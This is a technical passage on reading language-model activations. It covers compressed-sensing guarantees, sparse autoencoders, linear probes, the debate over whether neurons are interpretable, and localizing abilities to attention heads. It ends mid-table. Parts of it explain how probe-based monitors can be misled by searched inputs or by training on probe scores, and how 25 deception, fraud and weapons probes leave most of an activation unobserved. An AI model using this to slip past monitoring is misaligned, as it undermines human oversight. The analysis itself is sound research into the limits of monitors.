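A trained model has one fixed dictionary and processes many inputs, so the failure rate of a readout is what matters in everyday use. This makes the results for random sets more relevant, and Vompa describes random sets as the regime in which networks typically operate. Requiring a readout to work for every set is also stricter than necessary for language, because it covers sets that no text could produce, such as one in which the text is both entirely in French and entirely in German.

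The theorems for typical sets assume that which features are active does not depend on how their directions overlap. Training does not produce this independence. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so the presence of one raises the reading for the other. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap makes December look present. Such texts are rare in the training data, so the loss hardly penalizes the error. A trained dictionary may do better than a random one on familiar combinations and worse on unusual ones, and an average over ordinary text would mostly show the improvement.

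The worst case matters when someone searches for inputs that mislead a probe, or when the model's training depends on the probe's score. Both the search and the training can favour combinations of features whose interference adds up.

### Present, readable and used

An outsider who recovers 100 active features by l1 minimization uses a far more powerful decoder than the model's next layer, which computes weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinearity. The model might be unable to use the features recovered this way. Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed sparse autoencoders for finding features in language models, worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access, as quoted in a post by the Stanford AI Lab. A standard sparse autoencoder uses a weaker decoder, a single linear step followed by a ReLU.

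The Stanford researchers adapted a classical iterative method to run on large datasets and found that it performed about as well as sparse autoencoders on six benchmark measures. This suggests that the iterative method, though stronger, has no great advantage on those measures, but it doesn't show that the model uses the features either method finds. A weak decoder could also miss features that the model does use. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so a model could use features that a single linear step cannot recover.

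Changing the strength of the decoder doesn't settle the matter, because it involves three different properties:

- A feature is **present** if the activation carries information about its value, so that some decoder does better with the activation than without it.
- It is **readable by an outsider** if a decoder of a stated type recovers its value to within a stated error.
- It is **used by the model** if changing the feature in the activation changes what the model does.

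Recovery guarantees connect only the first two. The model's later layers measure h with their own weights, and these measurements have their own null space. If a feature's direction lies in that null space, the feature doesn't affect those layers, but an outside observer using different weights can still read it. This can easily happen in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running total, where information can survive without being used.

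*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a delay between where a language model encoded information and where it used it. The model inferred how much expertise its conversation partner had, and probes read this best at layer 8. Changing the activation there had no effect on the output. The same change did affect the output when made past the middle of the network, starting near layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so we don't yet know how common such delays are.

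A probe can succeed on something the model never learned to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a random, untrained layer, if wide enough, already allows a linear readout of whether any two given features are both active. A probe's success at reading "French and a question" is therefore not evidence that training created a feature for this combination. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may pick up a correlated property instead of the intended one, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

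The model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input, to study image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts that represent the objects changed the network's answer, although probes could read little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the same parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. Patching alone shows that a part matters, but not what information it carries.

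*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activation just before it answers "true" or "false" into features. It ranks these features by how strongly a probe's weights align with them and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in them. Changing features that ranked highly only for the probe altered the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. Changing a smaller group of features that ranked highly on both lists consistently affected both the score and the answer.

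## Whether the features are sparse and the dictionary can be found

So far we have assumed that the outsider knows the dictionary D. A language model comes with no list of feature directions, so researchers have to infer both D and the feature values z from activations. Barin Pacela and colleagues distinguish recovering z with a known D, which is ordinary compressed sensing, from finding D, which is dictionary learning and has its own conditions for success.

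### What makes a dictionary identifiable

Without sparsity, many dictionaries fit the activations equally well. For any invertible matrix M with n rows and n columns,

h = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z),

so DM explains every activation as well as D does, with different feature values. Most choices of M turn sparse lists into dense ones, and a reader who insists on sparse lists can discard them. Reordering the features always remains possible, as does doubling a direction and halving its feature's values, but neither changes which features exist.

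A small example shows how sparsity reveals the features' directions. Suppose activations have four dimensions and there are five features, at most two of which are active at once. Activations with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, and those with features 2 and 3 active lie in another. If any four directions are linearly independent, two such planes meet in a line only when they share a feature, and that line is the feature's direction. Someone with enough activations can find the planes, and from them the dictionary.

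The data must also be varied. If features 1 and 2 only ever occurred together, the activations would reveal the plane they span, but sparsity alone would not determine which two directions in that plane are the features. If their values also always had the same ratio, they would look like a single feature. Barin Pacela and colleagues cite classical theorems proving that D is identifiable when the data are sparse and diverse enough, but add that these theorems are only as useful as the optimization method used to find D.

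How sparse the features must be depends on the width of the activations. For activations of 4,096 numbers and ten million possible features, Barin Pacela and colleagues put the limit at about 185 active features, which corresponds to a constant of 2 in the usual formula. Nobody knows how many features are active at a typical token, so the first premise remains a hypothesis, even for models whose activations anyone can inspect.

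### When the reader has only the readings

Learning a dictionary D is harder for someone who sees only the readings y = Φh. Gleichman and Eldar named this problem blind compressed sensing. If the columns of a matrix N lie in the null space of Φ, then Φ(D + N) = ΦD, so D and D + N produce the same readings for every list of features. Collecting more samples with the same Φ does not help distinguish them. With 100 fixed readings of an activation of 4,096 numbers, each feature direction remains undetermined in at least 3,996 dimensions.

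Gleichman and Eldar obtain uniqueness by restricting D in advance. They consider a dictionary from a finite list of candidates, a dictionary whose columns are sparse combinations of known directions, and an orthogonal dictionary with a block structure. In the second case, each column of D equals D₀s for a known D₀ and a sparse s, so the matching column of A = ΦD is ΦD₀s. Once the reader has found A, this column is a compressed measurement of s, and l1 minimization can recover s if ΦD₀ has the null space property.

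A reader who wants only z does not need D, because the readings depend on the features only through A. Dictionary learning on the readings can in principle find A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if A meets the conditions above with r in place of d. But the features would be unnamed and not linked to directions in the model, and a feature whose column in A is all zeros would never appear. Changing Φ from one activation to the next can help, because a direction in the null space of one matrix may affect the readings from another.

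### Sparse autoencoders as one step of sparse recovery

Researchers with access to a model's full activations usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To see what it approximates, suppose an estimated dictionary D̂ is given and the feature values are never negative. Lasso, the version of l1 minimization that tolerates noise, then finds them by minimizing

½‖h − D̂z‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

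where λ sets the price of each unit of activity. One solver starts from z = 0 and repeats the step

z(t+1) = ReLU( z(t) + η · D̂ᵀ(h − D̂z(t)) − ηλ ),

where η is the step size. The middle term compares each direction with the part of h that the current estimate leaves unexplained. The last term lowers every entry by a fixed amount, and the ReLU removes those that fall below zero.

Because z starts at zero, the iterative solver's first step gives ReLU(η · D̂ᵀh − ηλ). A standard SAE encoder stops after one step of the same form, ReLU(Wh + b), with W in place of ηD̂ᵀ and b in place of −ηλ. The solver's later steps subtract the active features' contribution from h, so a feature that scored well only because it overlaps with another can drop out. An SAE compensates for the missing steps by training W, b and D̂ together, which adapts its encoder to the feature combinations in the training data.

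*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a single encoder pass can miss. Three feature directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and the features have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE that uses these directions as its encoder weights returns (0.3, 0, 0), missing the second and third features. An l1 solver with the same dictionary returns (0.4, 0.2, 0), which fits the activation exactly but still misses the third feature. As in the earlier example with these directions, equal values of all three cancel out, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged. The activation therefore doesn't determine the third feature, but the single pass also misses the second, which the solver detects.

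Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an SAE without biases, the true directions are the best solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. They assume that no two directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, or 8,192 at width 4,096, so the theorem does not apply to dictionaries with millions of entries. When more features are active, the same solution can shrink feature values or remove them. The training loss does not prevent this, because it measures how well the SAE rebuilds h, not z.

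### An experiment with known features

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Barin Pacela and colleagues made artificial activations. They drew a random matrix D. For each sample, they chose up to k active features, gave each feature a random value between 0 and 1, and computed the activation h = Dz, where z is the vector of feature values. Most tests used ten active features and a width set by the compressed-sensing formula with a constant of 2. For 100 features, the formula gives 47 dimensions.

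During training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, while in the test it appeared only with features from the second half. Every feature had occurred in training, so only the combinations were new. A method could do well in training by treating the features that usually appeared with feature 1 as a sign of its presence, but this clue was not available in the test.

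To score each method, Barin Pacela and colleagues matched its features with the true ones and averaged the correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, apart from order and scale. They gave the true dictionary to FISTA, a faster version of the iterative solver above. It scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, for lists of 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features. SAEs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5, even at widths where FISTA was almost perfect.

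An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder uses the dictionary badly. To separate these causes, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They also tested a classical method that learns a dictionary by alternately updating z and D̂.

| Dictionary | Decoder | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.83 or more |
| Learned by alternating updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
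| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | the SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

The columns of the SAE's dictionary pointed in the wrong directions, and better inference did not make up for this. Starting FISTA from the SAE's answer made no difference once the solver had converged, and varying λ over three orders of magnitude brought modest gains at best. The lengths of the learned columns were about right, and substituting the true lengths did not help.

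The one exception was a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of its encoder's output. With 100 features, its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. In the dictionary, 90% of the directions were close to the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 on new combinations when using it, but only 49% of the features that the encoder activated were correct.

TopK's advantage disappeared in larger problems. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, its encoder activated about ten, of which 3% were correct. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 and got roughly one right. The alternating method also failed at this size. Its directions and those of the SAEs had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. The width formula gives 125 dimensions here, where the nearest of 5,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.3 with a given target, so by this measure the learned dictionaries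 were hardly better than random ones.

Part of this failure may be due to too little data. The tests used 5,000 training samples, so with 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurred only about ten times. In a separate test with 100 features, the alternating method improved from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs reached only 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and a third type, JumpReLU, fell below 0.1. This test does not show how either approach would do with thousands of features and far more data.

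The artificial setting was otherwise favourable, because its dictionary was random and its features, apart from the first, were combined at random. In language, many features are related or form hierarchies, and Barin Pacela and colleagues expect a one-pass encoder's error to be largest in such cases.

### Ways to learn better dictionaries

An imperfect SAE dictionary can still be a useful starting point. With 100 features, the alternating method reached 0.94 on new combinations within five rounds when it started from the TopK dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. Both starts led to the same final score, so the SAE only saved time. Starting from the SAE did not save time with 5,000 features.

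The researchers at the Stanford AI Lab sped up K-SVD, a classical method, so that it could handle large datasets. K-SVD generalizes k-means clustering by assigning each activation to several directions at once. It then updates the directions to fit their activations, and repeats both steps. The researchers estimate that a simple implementation would take more than 30 days to learn a dictionary for language-model activations, while theirs takes eight minutes. They suggest that K-SVD and SAEs may reach similar benchmark results because both are close to the theoretical limit. But similar results can also occur when both dictionaries are wrong, as they did on the artificial data with 5,000 features.

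Another approach makes the data sparser. If two texts differ only in their language, the difference between their activations is D(z − z′), where z − z′ should have few nonzero entries even if z and z′ have many. Barin Pacela and colleagues point to work by Joshi and others that uses such differences to identify features. Someone has to choose or generate pairs of inputs that differ in only a few ways.

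Cui, Zhang and colleagues instead change the loss to give less weight to activation dimensions that mix many features, because errors there are less informative about the features themselves. In their experiments, this made the learned features easier to interpret. Using the method on a language model requires estimating how mixed each dimension is.

### What SAE scores leave open

Evidence that activations are sparse has to come from how well an SAE's sparse list of features accounts for the activations and the model's behaviour. The sparsity of the list is not itself evidence, because a TopK SAE set to 50 features returns at most 50 active ones for any input, including random numbers.

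A good score on common tests of the features does not show that training found the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and others in which SAE directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests of the kind that measure how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active, or how editing along its direction changes the output.

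A dictionary can still learn something when its directions stay close to their random starts. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.9 with its start can have a cosine of up to 0.44 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random start, so a small rotation can pick up a real signal. But a dictionary whose columns have cosines of 0.44 with the true directions is a poor basis for the recovery guarantees. A test that can't distinguish this dictionary from a good one therefore does not support the second premise.

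The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also matters to the model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a model whose activations at one layer were replaced with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Replacing activations at several layers could do more damage.

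Bushnaq's comparison relies on scaling curves, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used in training. Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve is hard. Converting the increase in loss into computing power is still informative, because the same increase is far more serious for a good model than for a weak one. An SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. The estimate is two years old, and newer SAEs may do better.

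Such a residual may arise because the encoder chooses the wrong features, the dictionary lacks some, or too many are active at once. The linear model h = Dz may also be wrong. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports that most concepts in the image models studied occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. Its method learns a small subspace for each feature and assumes that few subspaces are active.

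Compressed sensing can handle this change. If every feature occupies a plane, its value is two numbers, and the entries of z come in pairs. The earlier uniqueness condition then applies to pairs, so at least 4k readings are needed instead of 2k. An SAE with single directions can only approximate such a feature, for example by using a separate direction for each day of the week when the days form a circle.

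Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a more basic objection. Hewitt trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The same vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model well towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. If directions had fixed meanings, adding more of a vector would produce more of the same feature, and adding two vectors together would combine their features.

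Hewitt found these vectors by optimization, so they may push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. The vectors show that the model's response to a direction can be highly nonlinear, which is a problem for tests that add large amounts of a feature. They do not measure how well a sparse dictionary fits activations from ordinary text.

### The dispute over neurons

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the network already has a dictionary, so there is no need to learn one. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network whose hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers had turned away from neurons because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and superposition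 became the leading explanation for this behavior.

Cammarata, whose essay opened the dispute, considers this a misreading of the evidence. In one famous example, an image network seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it out. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now reports that nothing reads that combination. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data. Smaller versions of the network used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

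Cammarata describes a process in language models called recursive generalization. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

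In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

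AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also use them to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Random text is an easy comparison, however. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 5% and a neuron fired in one passage out of 100, it would fire in only about one in six of the flagged passages. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles.

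In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron's inputs look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

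The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion. It does not show whether the output vectors of different neurons overlap, which would limit recovery from an activation. The J-lens can also miss a contribution with no obvious connection to particular words.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This supports the view that neurons are readable, but a reader may need many of them to follow one piece of knowledge.

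The main published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), addresses sparsity. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
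|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. By ranking all active neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced the share needed to 12%.

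The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens sent to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The post does not report this check for Goodfire's model. It also does not test whether each neuron has one main role, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a later study. Each neuron could have a readable role even if the model needs hundreds of thousands of them for a token.

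### What a known neuron basis would change

If neurons are the right features, the second premise holds for the output of an MLP. Apart from any constant term, that output is exactly a sum of neuron activations times fixed vectors, and those vectors are part of the model's weights. Anyone with an open model can therefore read D from the weights instead of learning it, and can compute how much its columns overlap. They can also record the neuron activations z as the model runs, so they don't need to recover z from h.

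Recovery from h may still fail when only the activation is available. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons per token average about 4,600 in each of the 62 layers. Even if D is known, the MLP's output would need at least 9,200 dimensions to determine every list with that many nonzero entries, and it has 5,376. The 320 expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept out of 4,096 are a more promising case, because the usual formula gives about 820 readings with a constant of 1 and 1,630 with a constant of 2. But those numbers are for random matrices, leave out the shared expert and assume that the reader knows which experts the router chose.

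The residual stream is harder to read than the output of one MLP because it combines the contributions of many layers. The Gemma model has about 1.3 million neurons, or nearly 250 for each dimension of the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that the stream has a greater need for compression. On this view, both sides of the dispute could be partly right, because a model can compute with neurons that are not in superposition and still store their results along overlapping directions.

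A known basis would be most useful for checking a summary. For a linear probe with weights w, a neuron with output vector v changes the score by its activation times w · v. If w · v is zero, the neuron has no direct effect on the score, though it may affect it through later layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neurons as vectors whose strength depends on the context. A researcher could therefore calculate w · v for every neuron that writes to the stream before the probe. The same vectors could serve as the known directions D₀ in blind compressed sensing, if features are sparse combinations of them.

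Several neurons may add nearly the same vector, for example if more than one contributes "John". As with identical dictionary columns, the activation then reveals only the total of their contributions. This total can show whether the model is about to output "John", but not whether the name refers to the Gospel or to the password cracker John the Ripper.

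## Probes and other measurements chosen to answer a question

Recovering all the features in an activation requires a known dictionary, a sparse state and usually hundreds of measurements. But many people want to answer only one question, such as whether the text is French. If they know the question in advance, they can answer it with one well-chosen measurement, however many other features are active.

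### Detecting a signal without reconstructing it

Duarte, Davenport and colleagues (2006) showed in *Sparse Signal Detection from Incoherent Projections* how to detect signals from compressed measurements without reconstructing them. In *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements*, Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues (2010) worked out how much accuracy this loses. In their basic problem, a reader must decide whether a vector contains a known signal s plus random noise, or only noise.

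If the reader knows s when choosing the measurement, the best choice is a single reading with s itself as the weights, called a matched filter. It captures all of s and only the noise that lies along s. If s becomes known only later, the reader can take r random readings of the d numbers and test for s afterwards. These readings typically capture a fraction √(r/d) of the length of s, but the noise that competes with it is as large as before. The test score with the signal present is then about

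√(r/d) · ‖s‖₂ / σ

standard deviations higher than without it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry. The table applies this to a vector of 4,096 numbers and a signal ten times as long as σ, with a threshold that gives false alarms 10% of the time.

| Measurement | Separation in standard deviations | Signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random reading | 0.16 | 13% |
| 205 random readings | 2.2 | 83% |
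| 410 random readings | 3.2 | 97% |
| 1 matched reading | 10 | almost 100% |

In an activation, most of the "noise" comes from other features and is stronger in some directions than in others. The best weights therefore usually differ from the feature's own direction. In the earlier example, the probe that read "cat" exactly was perpendicular to the "happy" direction. Researchers usually find such weights by training on examples.

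### Many questions from one set of random readings

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives the number of random readings that preserve the answers to Q questions. Suppose that each question asks for a weighted sum w · h of the activation h, with weights w of length 1. A reader who has only y = Φh can estimate the answer as (Φw) · y. If the entries of Φ are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/r, independently of h and the questions, all Q estimates are within δ‖h‖₂ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β when

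r ≥ log(4Q/β) / (δ²/4 − δ³/6).

With δ = 0.2 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 1,490 readings for a thousand questions and about 2,290 for a million. The activation does not have to be sparse, and the reader doesn't need a dictionary.

But someone who knows the thousand questions in advance can take one reading for each and compute every weighted sum exactly. Random readings are more useful when there are several thousand questions, or when the questions come after the measurement. Davenport and colleagues describe a trade-off in which random measurements perform worse than a tailor-made filter but can later be used to test for signals that nobody had in mind when the measurements were taken.

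The permitted error is also proportional to the length of the whole activation. If 100 features have the value 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, the activation has a length of about 10. With δ = 0.2, the error can reach 2, which is too large for reading a feature with the value 1. Reducing the error to 0.5 requires δ = 0.05 and about 21,000 readings, five times the count of numbers in the activation. The lemma is more useful for coarse questions, such as which of a thousand very different stored activations is closest to the current one.

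### Linear and sparse probes

A linear probe computes w · h + b, where b is a constant, and an S-shaped function turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples, such as texts marked as French or not French. The probability depends on the activation h only through w · h, so the probe makes only one linear measurement of the activation.

A k-sparse probe uses only k inputs, which may be neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Because k counts the probe's nonzero weights, not the active features in the state, the success of a sparse probe is not evidence that the state is sparse. A probe that uses a single neuron can work well while thousands of other neurons are active. Even when only a few features are active, a probe may need weights on all 4,096 numbers of an activation to read one of them.

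Sparse probes could still be easier to train. Finding the weights is itself a sparse recovery problem, in which each labelled example gives some information about the unknown weights. If only a few SAE features matter for a question, a few examples might be enough to find them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE features. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and passed it through an SAE. They then trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activation directly, including linear probes and small neural networks.

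Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a practitioner gains from having SAE probes as an option when they try several methods, keep the one that does best on validation data and then use it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- With as few as two training examples, SAE probes brought no average improvement.
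- With only 5% of the examples in one of the classes, they brought none either.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped, a direct comparison with an ordinary linear probe showed no advantage.
- With test texts of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary probe.

One SAE feature shows how the last of these failures can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the standard measure, which is the chance that a positive example ranks above a negative one. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

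An earlier study by Bricken and others found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Unlike the probes described so far, those probes combined SAE features from all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%.

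SAE probes did have some success at exposing bad data. One feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery, although the single SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

These results cover SAEs published up to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Errors in SAE dictionaries may explain part of the poor results, but even a perfect dictionary might not help much with a single question. The SAE computes its features from the activation, so it cannot add information, and an ordinary probe can learn a useful direction without learning any of the others.

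### What 25 probes leave out

Suppose a monitoring system records 25 linear readings of each activation, and the model has a million possible features. If the readings were random, the formula k log(n/k) with a constant of 1 would require about 14 readings for one active feature and 26 for two. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and with a constant of 2, even one feature would need about 28. If the list of possible features could be narrowed to a thousand, 25 readings would be enough for four active features but not five, again with a constant of 1.

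Exact readings could in principle determine up to 12 active features, because recovering k features uniquely requires only 2k readings. But this recovery is unstable, as it is with the matrices built from powers.

Twenty-five trained probes can answer 25 separate questions even when 100 features are active, provided that interference is small. Each probe responds as little as possible to anything unrelated to its question, so the probes are poor measurements for recovering the rest of the state. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, 25 probes leave a null space of at least 4,071 dimensions.

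Most features that nobody asked about lie at least partly outside this null space, but they change the scores very little. A feature with the value 1 and a random direction typically changes each score by only a tenth as much as the combined interference from 100 other active features, so the reader would have no reason to suspect that something was missing.

The reader also cannot detect the omission by checking whether the scores are consistent with each other. If none of the 25 probes is a combination of the others, every possible set of scores corresponds to some activation. An unusual set of scores may be a warning, but a property nobody thought of can easily leave all the scores in their normal range. Low scores on probes for deception, fraud and weapons are evidence about those three subjects, but little evidence about any other.

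If the system saves the full activations, someone can train a new probe later and apply it to old data. If it saves only the probe scores, the information a new probe would need is lost. Saving a set of random readings is a middle option, because they keep a trace of nearly every feature but require a sparse decoder to separate the features.

### Follow-up questions

A reader may also choose each question after seeing the previous answer, as in twenty questions. In *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery*, Indyk, Price and Woodruff (2011) prove that this can reduce the number of readings needed for the Euclidean guarantee from order k log(n/k) to order k log log(n/k). The guarantee then holds for each signal with constant probability.

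Their method for finding one large entry among many small ones builds on the earlier trick of dividing one reading by another:

1. Divide the entries into groups at random and add up each group with random signs. Two readings, one of which weights each group by its number, have a ratio that identifies the group with the large entry.
2. Discard the other groups. The large entry is as big as before, but most of the small entries that disturbed the readings are gone.
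3. Divide the remaining entries into more groups than before. Because the large entry now stands out more, two readings are still enough.

The groups shrink faster with each round, so the number of rounds grows only with log log n. As n grows from a million to a trillion entries, its base-2 logarithm doubles from about 20 to about 40, while the logarithm of that logarithm rises only from about 4.3 to about 5.3. To find several large entries, the method repeats the search on random samples small enough that each often contains only one of them. A variant with two rounds also needs fewer readings than any fixed design when k is small and high accuracy is required.

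Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, reach a much less favourable conclusion for noisy readings. They assume that each reading's weights have a length of at most 1 and that its error is random and independent, with standard deviation σ. They prove that no adaptive strategy can lower the worst-case mean squared error by more than about a factor of log(n/k) compared with random readings and l1 minimization. For k = 100 active features out of n = 1,000,000, this factor is about 9. One might have hoped for a further factor of n/k, or 10,000, by using half the readings to find the active features and the other half to measure them.

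The active features are hard to find, and the search uses up the readings. The first readings have to cover every feature, and a reading that weights a million features equally gives each a weight of only 0.001. A feature with the value 20σ then contributes 0.02σ, far less than the noise. With 2,500 readings and about 100 active features of this size, the theorem implies that any strategy will make at least 50 errors on average in listing the active features.

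The adaptive methods did better on larger features. In simulations with a single nonzero entry among 512, their error fell rapidly once that entry exceeded a threshold. The 2012 paper *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* likewise notes that adaptive measurement sometimes, but not always, brings significant gains.

The two theorems do not conflict, because they assume different sources of noise. Indyk and colleagues assume exact readings of a signal whose many small entries act as noise, and each round of measurement removes most of these entries from consideration. Arias-Castro and colleagues add new noise to every reading, and no choice of measurement removes it.

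A saved activation is closer to the first case, since reading it again adds almost no error. But the adaptive method needs sums over arbitrary groups of features, which can't always be read from an activation. Each available reading is a row of A = ΦD, and so a combination of the 4,096 rows of D. With a million features, most groups have no reading that includes all their members and excludes every other feature. The reduction from k log(n/k) to k log log(n/k) measurements is therefore not guaranteed for activations.

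### Finding the attention heads behind an ability

An experiment that switches parts of a model on and off avoids this restriction. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads a model needs for a particular ability. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The unknown signal x has one entry per head, which is the change in test accuracy when that head is switched off.

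The method has four steps:

1. Choose a random group of heads and set their outputs to zero. For mathematics, each group contained about 2% of the heads, or 20.
2. Run the model on 100 problems and record its accuracy. This is one reading, and the matching row of the measurement matrix has a 1 for each head that was off and a 0 for the others.
3. Repeat this with other groups, arranged so that every head is off about equally often. With 100 runs, this is about twice per head.
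4. Use Lasso to find a sparse list of effects that explains the accuracies, and select the five heads with the most harmful effects.

For five important heads out of 1,024, k log(n/k) is about 27, so 100 runs is nearly four times what a constant of 1 would give. Testing every head separately takes 1,024 runs. A greedy search, which removes the most important head and then retests the rest, takes about 5,100 runs to select five.

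The table shows how many percentage points each score fell in Llama-3.1-8B after the five selected heads were removed. The swearing score is the number of swear words relative to the intact model's.

| Ability | Runs with compressed sensing | Compressed sensing | Each head once | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
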